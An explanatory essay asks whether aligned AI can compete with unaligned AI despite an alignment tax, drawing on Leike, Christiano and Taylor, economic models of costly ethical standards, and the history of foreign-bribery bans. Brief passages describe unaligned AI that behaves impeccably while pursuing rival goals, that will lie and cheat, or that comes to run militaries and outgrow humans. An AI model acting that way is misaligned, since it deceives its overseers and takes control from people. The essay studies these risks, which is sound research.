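# Ethical firms, policed rivals and competition with unaligned AI

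## The question and the argument about AI behind it

A costly standard is a rule of conduct that raises costs or lowers revenue for whoever follows it, and that a rival could skip. For example, some companies refuse to pay bribes, some clean up their exhaust gases, and some pay farmers more than the market price. How such companies survive alongside rivals that do none of this is an old question about business. It now applies to artificial intelligence too, because some researchers fear that AI systems built to serve people will lose out to systems with other goals.

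Image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture, offer a small example. OpenAI launched its generator, DALL·E 2, with conservative safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Jan Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, described the case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and warned that it shows only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. In general, he thought that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept large disadvantages of this kind unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them.

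Yet OpenAI is still in business. The safeguards may have cost little compared with the company's other income, or customers may have valued its caution in other products. In other industries, another possible explanation is that courts or regulators punish competitors who skip the standard. It matters which explanation is right, because not all of them apply to competition with an unaligned AI system.

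### Aligned AI, unaligned AI and the alignment tax

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want. An unaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Paul Christiano, who earlier ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, explained the difference to Daniel Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP with a stock example in which a system wants the long-run future to contain a great many paperclips and people want human flourishing. The outcome is then some compromise between the two, which may be nearly all paperclips if the AI is much more competent than people.

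The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes, and one that serves a swindler will help swindle people. An unaligned AI may behave impeccably for as long as that suits its purposes.

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI compared with an unaligned one. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, count developers' time, additional computing power and worse performance as part of the tax, as well as money. If there were no tax, they argue, an aligned system would perform as well as an unaligned one, and nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment would make the system useless, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

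Leike made the idea measurable. If aligning a model makes it worse at some task, the company can often recover the lost quality by using more computing power per answer, for instance by generating two answers and keeping the better one. If it has to do that every time, the performance tax is 100%. If it has to do it for one task in ten, the tax is 10%, and Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to another supplier. He counted separately the alignment work, which he roughly guessed at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for the aligned version, InstructGPT, and the delay before release, which had fallen from about nine months to three.

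The tax can also be negative. On prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, human judges preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The original had not been trained to be helpful, which made it awkward to use. Leike added that the comparison ignores content restrictions, which may have their own tax. Similarly, some good conduct in business attracts customers and some only costs money.

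According to the LessWrong entry, Christiano distinguishes between getting people to pay the tax and reducing it, either by advancing methods that developers already know how to align or by making other methods easier to align. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, divide the first response into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate to pay together. The history of companies is mostly relevant to this first response. A developer that pays alone may lose customers to those that do not, and a group that agrees to pay needs some way of dealing with members who cheat.

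### The strategy-stealing assumption

An influential argument that aligned AI would hold its own if the tax were small enough relies on an assumption Paul Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources useful for many different ends, such as money, land or computers. It matters because people have not yet settled what they want from the future and need to keep their options open.

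Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, illustrated the idea with a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, competing against a paperclip maximizer. The utilitarian can do everything the paperclip maximizer does until the end, when one turns its resources into happiness and the other turns them into paperclips. Until then, neither gains an advantage from its final goal.

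In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can split into 99 groups, each with 1% of resources, and each group can follow the AI's strategy. They should then end up with 99% of resources in expectation. The assumption requires only that a strategy at least this good is available to them, not that they copy the AI. They might do better by other means, for instance by acting together to shut the AI down.

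The mathematics behind the example comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In her model, each of n players chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed prize. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the division.

Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. Taylor proves that if the coalition knows everyone else's policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With 1,000 players, 10 of them in the opposing coalition, k is 100. In the proof, the 990 players in the majority divide into 99 groups of 10, and each group chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the opposing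 coalition. By symmetry, the 99 groups and the opposing coalition all expect equal shares of the prize, so the majority expects 99 hundredths of it.

The majority does not need to understand the world as well as its opponent, because when it copies the opponent's policy it also copies any insight the opponent has into the unknown fact. It does not need to be better organised than the opponent either, since only the players within each group of 10 have to act together.

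The guarantee is limited even within the model. It rises in steps, so a coalition of exactly two thirds of the players is guaranteed two thirds of the prize, while one just short of that is guaranteed only half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition just short of two thirds gets no more than half. A coalition of less than half the players is guaranteed nothing. Taylor constructs games in which any majority takes almost the whole prize. Only players who pick the most popular action share the prize, and the majority agrees on an action chosen at random from a long list, which outsiders can hardly guess. The humans in Christiano's example are safe because they start with 99%, but the theorem would guarantee them nothing if they started with 40%.

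Taylor herself thought the serious difficulty was copying. In the real world, a good move depends on an agent's circumstances. An AI that owns a copper mine profits by digging, but a group without a mine cannot do the same by digging wherever it happens to be. The majority would have to copy the opponent's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not see how to extract that from watching another agent.

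### Why aligned AI has to be competitive

The argument fails if the two sides do not have the same options, so Christiano makes it conditional on solving the alignment problem. If people could build highly capable AI only in unaligned form, that AI would have a cognitive advantage that nobody else could copy.

How much a tax matters depends on whether the aligned side pays it once or repeatedly. In an invented example, humans with aligned AI begin with 99 units and unaligned AI begins with one. If the human side pays a 10% tax once, it keeps 89.1 units, which is still 98.9% of the total. But if both sides reinvest, the unaligned side doubles its holdings each period, and the aligned side ends each period with 10% less than doubling would have given it, the humans lose their majority in the 44th period. A tax on growth therefore changes the basic dynamics. Christiano makes a related point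 about patience, that an unaligned AI may gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do, but that this does not change the basic dynamics.

Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's proposals, argued in the comments on the 2019 post that some of the tax may come from the feature that makes an AI safe, its deference to its user. A deferential AI will also defer to its user's mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit, and it might never carry out a strategy too subtle for its user to understand. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that acquires resources for its user and judges for itself which ones will be useful, while leaving the user in control, rather than one that waits for instructions such as starting a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower instructions, and suspected him of relying on the narrow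 kind when he argued for safety and the broad kind when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow kind belonged to an intermediate step in training. The exchange did not settle how much control people can keep without slowing their AI down.

Dai also disliked the word "assumption", which to him suggested that Christiano simply took the claim to be true. Christiano explained that he meant a premise to use in other arguments, and agreed that the research goal of making the claim true could use a better name.

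### What companies seem to prove

Companies that bear ethical or legal costs often survive for decades alongside companies that would rather avoid them. For example, they refuse contracts that require a bribe, or install equipment that doesn't benefit the customer. If less scrupulous rivals don't drive these companies out of business, perhaps aligned AI can also bear a modest, permanent competitive disadvantage without losing the future to unaligned AI.

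The objection is that somebody policed the rivals in those cases. A court, regulator, industry body or group of customers may detect a company's breach of a standard and penalize it. The breach is then profitable only if the saving exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. Where the penalty is heavy enough, honest conduct is cheaper, so an honest company's survival is evidence that enforcement works but only weak evidence of how honest companies would fare without it.

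The objection does not rule out the comparison in advance. Customers preferred InstructGPT to the unaligned model without any regulator intervening. Some companies may likewise keep costly standards where enforcement is weak or absent, because they earn enough to afford them. The informative cases are those in which the enforcer reached only some of the competitors, or could not see what they were doing. If companies that kept the standard stayed competitive in those cases, that supports the analogy. If they fell behind until an enforcer arrived, then the hopeful argument about AI also needs an enforcer, one that could catch an unaligned AI and penalize it.

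### Companies that build AI, and the AI systems themselves

Writers on the alignment tax often switch between two kinds of competition without saying so. Leike's example of image generators is about competition between companies that build AI. OpenAI, Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion) and Midjourney competed for customers, and safeguards reduced a company's sales. Christiano's 99-to-1 example is about competition between AI systems, in which unaligned AI holds resources and uses them for its own ends. In that case, the alignment tax reduces what people can achieve against the unaligned AI.

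Competition between companies affects competition between AI systems. If customers desert the companies that pay for alignment, a larger share of the world's computing power will run systems that nobody tried to align, and the humans may begin with far less than 99%. But the two contests involve different kinds of rival, which changes what an enforcer can do. A company that cuts corners has owners, a bank account and executives whom a court can summon. The people who run it usually want to make money and stay out of prison, and they may welcome a rule that binds everyone, since it spares them from having to cut corners to compete.

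Carlsmith distinguishes races that coordination could fix from conflicts in which one side has an advantage because of what it values. In the first kind, every participant would prefer that all slow down, as when two countries build up arsenals that neither wants. Coordination is often difficult, but many disputes among AI companies over safety look like this. In the second kind, one side may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, which good agents are not. Or it may want only to grow and consume, like a swarm of locusts, and then no agreement to grow more slowly could appeal to it. A paperclip maximizer is easier to deal with in this respect, because it too would rather not waste material it wants for paperclips.

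The term "alignment tax" therefore covers two disadvantages. The first is the difficulty of giving an AI good values at all, which research can reduce. The second comes from the content of those values, such as a refusal to deceive, and would remain even if researchers completely solved the technical problem. The ethical company's disadvantage resembles the second, because the company knows how to pay a bribe but chooses not to.

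Filan asked Christiano how an unaligned AI would be worse than a really bad employee, since companies already know how to handle employees with rival interests. Christiano said the comparison was not a bad one, but the scale would be different. In a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking, there might be ten bad employees for every human being. He added that unless people were careful, AI systems would also be running most of the militaries that mattered. A government trying to punish unaligned systems could then have to send other unaligned systems to do it.

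## What economics says about costly standards under competition

There is a simple economic argument that honest companies cannot last unless somebody polices their rivals. Andrei Shleifer made it in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), using examples such as child labour and inflated company earnings. Other economists have since found conditions under which the argument fails. Much depends on whether the honest company can still cover its costs, and on what a company that breaks the rules has to lose.

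### How a rival's saving removes a standard

Shleifer assumes that a firm's owner cares about behaving well and pays for it out of her income. He treats good behaviour as a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer and less as they get poorer.

Suppose a pair of shoes costs 95 to make with child workers and 98 without them, including the return that investors need to keep their money in the firm. While every shoemaker employs only adults, shoes sell for 100. The honest owner earns 2 a pair and could earn 5 by hiring children, so the standard costs her 3. Then a rival hires children and cuts its price to 99. If she matches that price, she earns 1 a pair. The standard still costs her 3, but she is poorer, so on Shleifer's assumption she is less willing to pay for it. If the rival cuts its price to 97 and she matches it, she loses 1 a pair. However much she dislikes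 child labour, she must then hire children, find money elsewhere or close.

The argument explains how a practice can spread even among owners who dislike it, which greed alone would not explain. Shleifer applied similar reasoning to competition for investors. A company that exaggerates its earnings can push up its share price, raise money more cheaply and use its shares to buy other companies, possibly including an honest competitor. He also said that conduct people condemn is not always harmful on balance, since for some poor families the alternative to child labour is hunger.

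Shleifer considered three remedies and did not expect much from any of them. Some economists hope that markets will correct the problem in the long run, because customers will eventually pay more for shoes made without child labor. Shleifer replied that most shoppers look for a low price and think little about the workers, so a subcontractor that refused to hire children would go out of business before opinion changed.

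Persuasion and boycotts work better on firms that earn rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns rent from its name. In the shoe example, a famous brand might sell for 102 while its rival sells for 97. The brand would then earn 4 a pair with the standard and 7 without it, and protesters might well shame it into meeting the standard. They cannot get the same result from a firm that earns no rent.

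Shleifer thought that regulation was likely to fail against cost-cutting competition, especially where governments have little power to enforce their laws. He pointed out that corruption and child labour remain common even though governments ban them.

He was nevertheless optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. He also thought that as people become richer, their moral views gradually come to favor cooperation and inclusion over loyalty to their own group. His optimism depended partly on enforcement, because he expected richer societies to pay for a government that enforces its rules. The essay supports the argument with examples and does not measure how much competition lowers standards.

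### When competition makes no difference

In *The Morality of Markets*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (2023) modelled the owner's choice in more detail and reached a different result. They started from a common excuse for making an immoral trade, that another supplier will make it if this one refuses. Arms dealers use this excuse, as do doctors who prescribe too many opioids. It assumes that suppliers would like to behave better but would lose customers by doing so, that they care about the consequences of what they do, and that their customers gain from the bad behaviour. If the harm will happen anyway, refusing seems only to lose the supplier business.

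The excuse doesn't account for price, which a supplier can usually change as well as its conduct. For example, a company that admits the flaws in its product will lose some buyers, but it can win them back by charging less. It then has as many customers as before, they are better informed, and nobody else has stepped in to mislead them.

In the model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, called a. Its owner wants profit plus some weight, α, on the good that the conduct does. If W(a) is that good per unit sold, c(a) the cost of making a unit and φ(a) what the conduct costs the customer in money terms, the owner chooses the level at which

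αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side is the value she places on behaving slightly better, and the right side is what that costs her, including the discount that keeps her customers from leaving. Neither the number of competitors nor customers' sensitivity to price appears in the equation, so greater competition does not change her conduct.

This happens because, when prices are free to move, two effects cancel out exactly. When customers become more willing to switch, ethical conduct drives more of them away. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so losing one matters less.

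The result holds only if owners care about harm in proportion to the quantity they sell, the cost of better conduct is also proportional to that quantity, and prices are free to change. If a regulator fixes the price, suppliers can compete only through their conduct, and more competition lowers standards when customers like the bad behaviour. A doctor on a fixed fee, for instance, can attract patients by signing sick notes too easily. When customers prefer ethical suppliers, more competition under a fixed price raises standards.

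A firm that is already breaking even also cannot absorb a lower price. Suppose the shoemaker values using adult labour at 4 a pair. At a price of 100 she prefers to keep the standard, because 2 in profit plus 4 in satisfaction is more than the 5 in profit she would make without it. She prefers it by the same margin at 99, and even at 97, but at 97 she would lose 1 a pair and cannot pay for the loss. At prices of 98 or more, she differs from Shleifer's owner only in that her value stays at 4 while the owner's shrinks as income falls. Below 98, neither can keep the full standard without outside money.

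Dewatripont and Tirole found that this limit matters most for very ethical owners and for non-profit organisations. When customers gain from the bad behaviour and competition is intense, all suppliers end up behaving like the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking entrant can be enough to lower standards in a market previously served only by non-profits. They therefore recommend sheltering non-profits from such rivals rather than weakening competition in general. The preferences of staff, investors and customers still matter, because they directly change the firm's costs and sales.

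Some evidence supports both parts of the theory, although Dewatripont and Tirole call for more. They cite Arnould and colleagues (2005), who found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when paying and replacing managers. Donors responded by giving less. In a laboratory market run by Bartling and colleagues (2015), sellers set prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper polluting one. Greater competition did not make them care less about the people the pollution harmed.

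In an experiment by Falk and colleagues (2020), participants could not choose a price. When one person alone could save a mouse by giving up €10, many did. When the mouse survived only if eight people all gave up the money, many more kept it. So the excuse that someone else will do it does influence people, at least when they have no other way to respond. Neither experiment put a firm at risk of closing, which is when competition does the most damage according to the theory.

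### Which misconduct survives in which market

The results so far concern owners who weigh ethics against profit, and *Competition and Misconduct* (John Thanassoulis, 2023) adds a regulator. In its model, firms set prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then decides in private how much to cheat. Afterwards, the regulator tries to prove the cheating, and is more likely to succeed the more a firm cheats. If it succeeds, the firm is fined a share of its profit.

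When a new firm enters the market, the existing firms lose customers. Entry changes how much they cheat only by changing prices, because at unchanged prices the gain from cheating, the owner's guilt and the expected fine would all shrink in proportion. Where products are nearly identical, firms cut prices to win customers back. Their profit margins shrink, so the regulator has less profit to confiscate, the fine deters less and cheating increases. Where some customers strongly prefer a particular firm's product, that firm may earn more by raising its price and selling mainly to them. It then has more to lose on each sale, and it cheats less.

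Thanassoulis also distinguishes two kinds of moral dilemma. In the first, people reason about how much harm they would do, so people at a small firm who cheat a few customers feel only a little guilt. In the second, people recoil from the act itself, however few customers it affects. He models this emotional reaction as a fixed cost that only a large gain can outweigh. He conjectures that selling unsuitable financial products belongs to the first kind and money laundering to the second, but says how to classify misconduct in finance is an open question.

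| Products | Dilemma | Few firms | Many small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | Reasoned | No misconduct | Misconduct, which grows as firms enter |
| Nearly identical | Emotional | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| Distinctive | Reasoned | Misconduct, which shrinks as firms enter | No misconduct |
| Distinctive | Emotional | Misconduct, which shrinks as firms enter | No misconduct |

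When the number of firms is moderate and the dilemma is emotional, the same market may settle into either clean or corrupt behaviour. Misconduct disappears if enough customers expect cheating and the harm is severe enough, because wary customers distrust low prices. For example, if each dollar gained by cheating costs the customer five dollars, the reasoned kind of misconduct cannot persist once 40% of customers anticipate it.

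Real markets fit no simple rule linking the number of competitors to misconduct. British firms mis-sold payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments, in a market with 6,619 active firms in 2008. The scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, arose among a group of 7 to 18 banks.

Thanassoulis questioned Shleifer's premise that richer people are more ethical, but his own results depend on the fine. In his model of reasoned dilemmas, competition encourages cheating because it weakens the punishment. If the fine is set to zero, margins no longer affect the decision to cheat. Each owner then cheats either as much as she can or not at all, depending on how much she minds the harm, and the number of competitors makes no difference. Dewatripont and Tirole found something similar. Thanassoulis also found that if small firms are harder for regulators to catch, the danger in crowded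 markets with identical products gets worse.

### Staff, customers and trading partners

Robert Frank (1996), in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, gave reasons why a responsible firm might survive without rents or an enforcer. Many business relationships involve a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from trusting each other but one could profit by betraying the other. For instance, a supplier may refuse to build special machinery for a customer who could demand a lower price once the machinery is in place. Contracts cannot cover every such case. Frank argued that responsible firms solve these problems with employees, customers and other firms better than opportunistic firms do, because people expect them to keep their word.

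People may also prefer to deal with such firms even when they know their own purchases are too small to change anything. Employees may accept lower pay for work they believe in. If the honest shoemaker's staff accept 3 less in wages per pair, the firm's cost falls from 98 to 95 and it can match its rival's price without losing money.

*Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, a 2008 review by Forest Reinhardt, Robert Stavins and Richard Vietor, found the evidence for this effect in wages inconclusive. Non-profit organisations generally pay less than companies, but the difference disappears once researchers account for the characteristics of workers and employers. Chief executives of companies in an index of socially responsible firms earn about as much as other chief executives in their industries.

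Better evidence for Frank's argument comes from firms that match their employees' donations to charity. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* reports that these firms have higher labour productivity and appear more often on a list of the 100 best companies to work for. Generosity may attract good workers, or productive firms may have more money to give. Either way, matching donations is a much smaller burden than refusing to use a cheaper production method.

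Investors who accept lower returns could also keep an honest firm going. But as Reinhardt and colleagues describe, less responsible firms earn higher returns relative to their share price, so their owners accumulate capital faster and may come to dominate the market. An unaligned AI whose growth isn't slowed by ethical standards would gain on its competitors in the same way.

Reinhardt and colleagues also listed six conditions under which firms can keep providing benefits to people other than their customers. They include regulation that binds competitors too, actions that cost almost nothing (such as a restaurant giving away leftover food), and actions that save money or increase sales. All six involve government intervention, imperfect competition or both. In *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, Frank and the philosopher Philip Pettit considered whether the wish for other people's good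 opinion could restrain companies, and acknowledged that such restraint may be considerably harder to achieve among commercial competitors.

### The expected penalty

Where trust and rents are not enough to keep firms to a standard, somebody has to make breaching it unprofitable. The standard way to calculate what this takes comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in another way. Criminals can therefore have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. A firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk would breach the standard if the saving exceeded the expected penalty.

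Weak enforcement can make cheating less profitable and still leave the honest firm unable to compete. The shoemaker who hires children saves 3 a pair. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching this, the penalty must reach 30 a pair to remove the gain, because 10% of 30 is 3. A penalty of 20 raises the shoemaker's expected cost only from 95 to 97 a pair, so the shoemaker still breaks even at a price of 97, where the honest firm loses 1 a pair.

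Becker's analysis includes the cost of police and courts, so it may be cheaper to catch fewer firms and fine each one more, but only if the firms can pay the larger fines. For example, a 1% chance of a penalty of 300 has the same expected cost to a firm as a 10% chance of 30.

Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a party cannot pay in full what a court finds it liable for. He called such a party judgment-proof and noted that firms as well as individuals can be. If the rival shoemaker can lose only 20 a pair, a fine of 300 deters it no more than a fine of 20. The chance of catching it must then rise from 10% to 15% to keep its expected loss at 3 a pair. If it can lose only 3, inspectors must catch it every time, and if it can lose less than that, no fine will deter it at all.

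Shavell (2005) showed that parties with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause engage in harmful activities too often and take too little care. Governments can require a minimum level of assets, or insurance, for entering a risky business. Shavell pointed out that both remedies may keep out people who have little money but would do no harm. Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot see how the customer behaves.

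Rent therefore helps a standard survive by giving honest firms money to pay for it and dishonest firms something to lose. Thanassoulis cites Keeley (1990), who argued that the fear of losing a valuable licence restrains a bank from taking risks. Keeley found that American banks took more risk when investors expected lower future profits from them, although later studies have had mixed results on whether the pattern holds.

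### Four questions for the cases

Customers who object to child labour may still buy shoes made by children, because those shoes look the same as shoes made by adults. If the evidence of a breach stays inside the firm, the chance of detection may be close to zero, however strict the law is.

The threat of a penalty deters only those who expect to be around when it is imposed, so the enforcer must be able to trace a breach to a party that will still exist. A brand may blame a subcontractor, and the subcontractor may close and reopen under another name.

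To deter a breach, the loss to a party that is caught must exceed what it gained by enough to make up for the times nobody catches the breach. The loss need not be money, since the managers of a company with no assets may still fear prison or the end of their careers.

Whether a standard is enforced depends partly on whether the enforcer is stronger than those it polices and independent of them. An inspector cannot punish a firm that can ignore him, and he may not want to punish one that pays his salary.

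## Foreign bribery: a ban that bound only some competitors

In the mid-1970s, American investigators found that many of the country's largest companies had been paying foreign politicians and officials to win business. Exxon admitted giving $46 million to Italian political parties, and the aerospace company Northrop disclosed $30 million in payments to foreign agents over two years, according to an account on Longreads. By 1976 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, had taken legal action against 65 large corporations.

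Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It made bribing a foreign official to win or keep business a crime for American companies, with fines and possible prison terms for executives. It also required companies with shares registered in the United States to keep proper accounts, which makes bribes harder to hide.

For more than a decade, Sweden was the only other country to pass a similar law. American companies therefore had to follow a costly standard while nearly all their foreign rivals could go on bribing abroad.

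### What American companies lost

*Forbidden Payment* (Hines 1995) examined four indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common, and found that all four fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the Act had weakened the competitive position of American companies without making bribery much less important in those countries.

John Graham's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984) had reached the opposite conclusion a decade earlier. Graham compared America's market share in countries where the Act was said to discourage trade with its share elsewhere, and found no difference. His study covers only the first few years and looks at exports, while Hines looked at the wider operations of American companies abroad, so both may be right.

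Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991) found losses in some places and not others. Anna D'Souza writes in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: Changing the Currents of Trade* that they found business declined particularly in countries where the United States had no regional advantage. This fits the economic argument about rent, that a company with an edge in a market can refuse to bribe and still make some sales, but a company without one may lose the contract.

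The losses are surprising because the government hardly enforced the Act. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions from 1978 to the end of 2000, or about two a year. Executives may have feared prison even when the risk was small, and may also have been unsure what the law allowed. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, surveyed 250 large companies for its report *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business*. It found that companies had tightened their codes of conduct and accounting controls because of the Act, but were widely dissatisfied with its unclear accounting rules. A cautious company might avoid a corrupt country altogether, and so lose honest business there too.

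### Why companies asked for a wider ban

American companies complained about the Act throughout its first decade. Congress kept it, although repeal would have removed their disadvantage. In 1988 Congress clarified the rules, allowed small payments that speed up routine paperwork, and instructed the president to negotiate with other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about banning foreign bribery too.

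Ellen Gutterman's *Easier Done Than Said* examines why such powerful lobbies failed to get rid of the law. She argues that companies found it easier to pay bribes than to defend them in public. A lobbyist who asked Congress to restore the right to bribe would have had to explain why bribery was acceptable. Lobbyists could, without embarrassment, ask the government to impose the same rule on foreign competitors, which would also remove the disadvantage.

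Companies also had a financial reason to prefer a wider ban. Suppose two equally good firms compete for a contract worth 20 in profit, and each has to pay a bribe of 5 to stay in the running. Each wins half the time, so each expects to earn 5 after paying the bribe. If neither can bribe, each still wins half the time but expects to earn 10. This resembles the races that Carlsmith thought coordination could fix. A firm that wins only because it bribes would lose under the wider ban, so it had no reason to support it.

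Foreign governments had less reason to agree. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky explain in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2017) that a country that is alone in punishing its companies for bribery only puts them at a disadvantage. Each government would like the others to enforce a ban while its own companies keep paying bribes. Negotiations began in 1989 but didn't produce an agreement until the end of 1997.

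### The Convention and its enforcers

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention came into force in February 1999. Each member must make it a crime under its own law for its companies to bribe foreign officials. According to the official commentary reprinted in Mark Pieth (2014), members need only impose equally effective penalties and can keep their own legal traditions. The original members accounted for about 64% of the world's exports and 85% of foreign direct investment. The Convention now has 46 members, but non-members include China, Taiwan and Singapore.

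The OECD cannot punish a member that ignores the Convention. Drago Kos, who chaired the working group in charge of it, said that members are sovereign states and that the procedure depends mainly on their concern for their image. Officials from other member countries review each country's record and publish a report, which the country under review cannot block. The first two rounds of reviews mostly checked whether governments had passed suitable laws. From 2010, a third round examined what governments did about actual bribery. The reviewers criticised Australia, for instance, because 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions in only one case.

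Enforcement increased after that. By one count, members brought 259 foreign bribery cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014. But the increase came mostly from a few countries, and the OECD's secretary-general acknowledged that over half the members had done little or nothing.

In 1998 Congress extended the Act to foreign companies whose bribery had some connection to the United States, often a slight one. A Japanese or French company could now face American prosecutors even if prosecutors at home took no interest. American authorities had brought 461 enforcement actions by about 2018, more than 400 of them after 2000. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter argue in *Policeman for the World* that how much the Act harms American companies depends on how far it reaches and deters their foreign rivals.

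### Counting a crime that both sides hide

Nobody has a full record of bribes, because the company that pays and the official who takes the money both want to keep the payment secret, and there may be no victim who knows about it.

Counting prosecutions is misleading because a government that investigates its companies thoroughly will uncover more bribery than one that does nothing, making the stricter country look more corrupt. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2012), in *How much do firms pay as bribes*, studied 166 prominent cases. Such cases provide detail about payments, but they may not resemble undiscovered bribes.

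Surveys can mislead because companies may decline to answer. Jensen and Malesky analysed a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam, which asked directly about unofficial payments. Among companies from Convention countries, the share that declined to answer rose from about 26% to 33% after the third round of reviews began. If the companies that stopped answering were the ones that bribed, bribery would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

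Their solution was a list experiment. The survey gave each company a list of things firms do to speed up business registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and asked how many it had done, but not which. A random half of the companies saw three harmless items, and the other half saw the same three plus "paid informal charge to expedite procedures." Nobody could tell from a company's total whether it had bribed, but researchers could compare the averages. The first group averaged 1.629 activities and the second 1.882. The difference, 0.253, means that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe to register.

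The experiment probably underestimates total bribery because it measures only direct payments. A company can also hire a consultant, pay a bill that doesn't list a bribe, and avoid finding out what the consultant did with the money. The experiment misses these bribes because hiring a law or consulting firm was one of its harmless items.

### What happened in Vietnam

Vietnam was a useful place to test the Convention's effects because about 59% of its foreign investors came from member countries and the rest did not. Jensen and Malesky compared companies that registered before 2010 with those that registered later.

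| Home country of company | Paid a bribe to register, before 2010 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention member | 30% | 22% |
| Outside the Convention | 21% | 27% |

Adjusted for differences between the companies, such as size and industry, bribery among companies from member countries had fallen by 19 percentage points relative to the others. Part of this difference came from an increase in bribery by companies outside the Convention.

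Jensen and Malesky also compared companies from Japan and South Korea, which were subject to the Convention, with companies from Taiwan and Singapore, which were not. The relative fall was similar, at 21 points. Taiwan's absence from the Convention makes the comparison more convincing, because its dispute with China makes it hard for Taiwan to join international organisations, whatever its views on bribery. Neither Japan nor South Korea had punished much foreign bribery in this period, so they attributed the effect to companies' fear for their reputations. The companies may also have feared American prosecutors.

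Companies whose home governments had investigated or punished at least some bribery lowered their bribery rate by roughly 8 points. Companies outside the Convention bribed more than before, so the drop relative to them was about 22 points. Companies whose governments did nothing bribed about as often as before. That last estimate is imprecise, but the results suggest that scrutiny may keep companies from getting worse and that they improve only when they face some risk of punishment.

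The survey also covered kickbacks for government contracts, which about 19% of competing companies had paid. It did not cover kickbacks before 2010, so Jensen and Malesky could not tell whether the Convention had reduced them.

### Leakage

Jensen and Malesky had not expected companies outside the Convention to bribe more, and they later suggested three possible reasons. Bribery may have been rising throughout Vietnam, as many observers believed it had since the country joined the World Trade Organization. Officials may have demanded more from the companies that could still pay, to make up for lost income. Or the Convention may have driven out honest investors, leaving less competition in some industries.

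Leakage is the shift of banned conduct to competitors the ban does not cover. *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention can reduce bribery by companies from member countries while increasing it by companies from other countries.

Suppose a company outside the Convention is considering a bribe of 3 for a contract that would earn it 10. Three rivals are also bribing, and all four have an equal chance of winning. The company's expected earnings are 2.5, less than the bribe, so it doesn't pay. If the Convention then stops two of the rivals from bribing, the company's chance rises to one half and its expected earnings to 5, so it pays the bribe. Bribery has become profitable because the two rivals stopped, even though the company's ethics and the official's price are unchanged.

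Less productive companies are especially likely to respond this way because they would lose a fair contest. In Vietnam, the share of investors from countries that enforced the Convention fell, while the share from other countries rose. Some of the apparent compliance was concealment, since companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses.

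The Duke Center for International Development, in *Did OECD Anti Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, summarises the research as showing that bribery rose enough outside the Convention to offset the reduction inside it. Jensen and Malesky's figures support this only after adjustment. If 59% of investors came from member countries throughout, the raw percentages imply that the share of all foreign companies paying bribes fell from about 26% to 24%. The adjusted estimates imply a fall of about 5 points among companies from member countries and a rise of 14 points among the others, which would raise the total by about 3 points.

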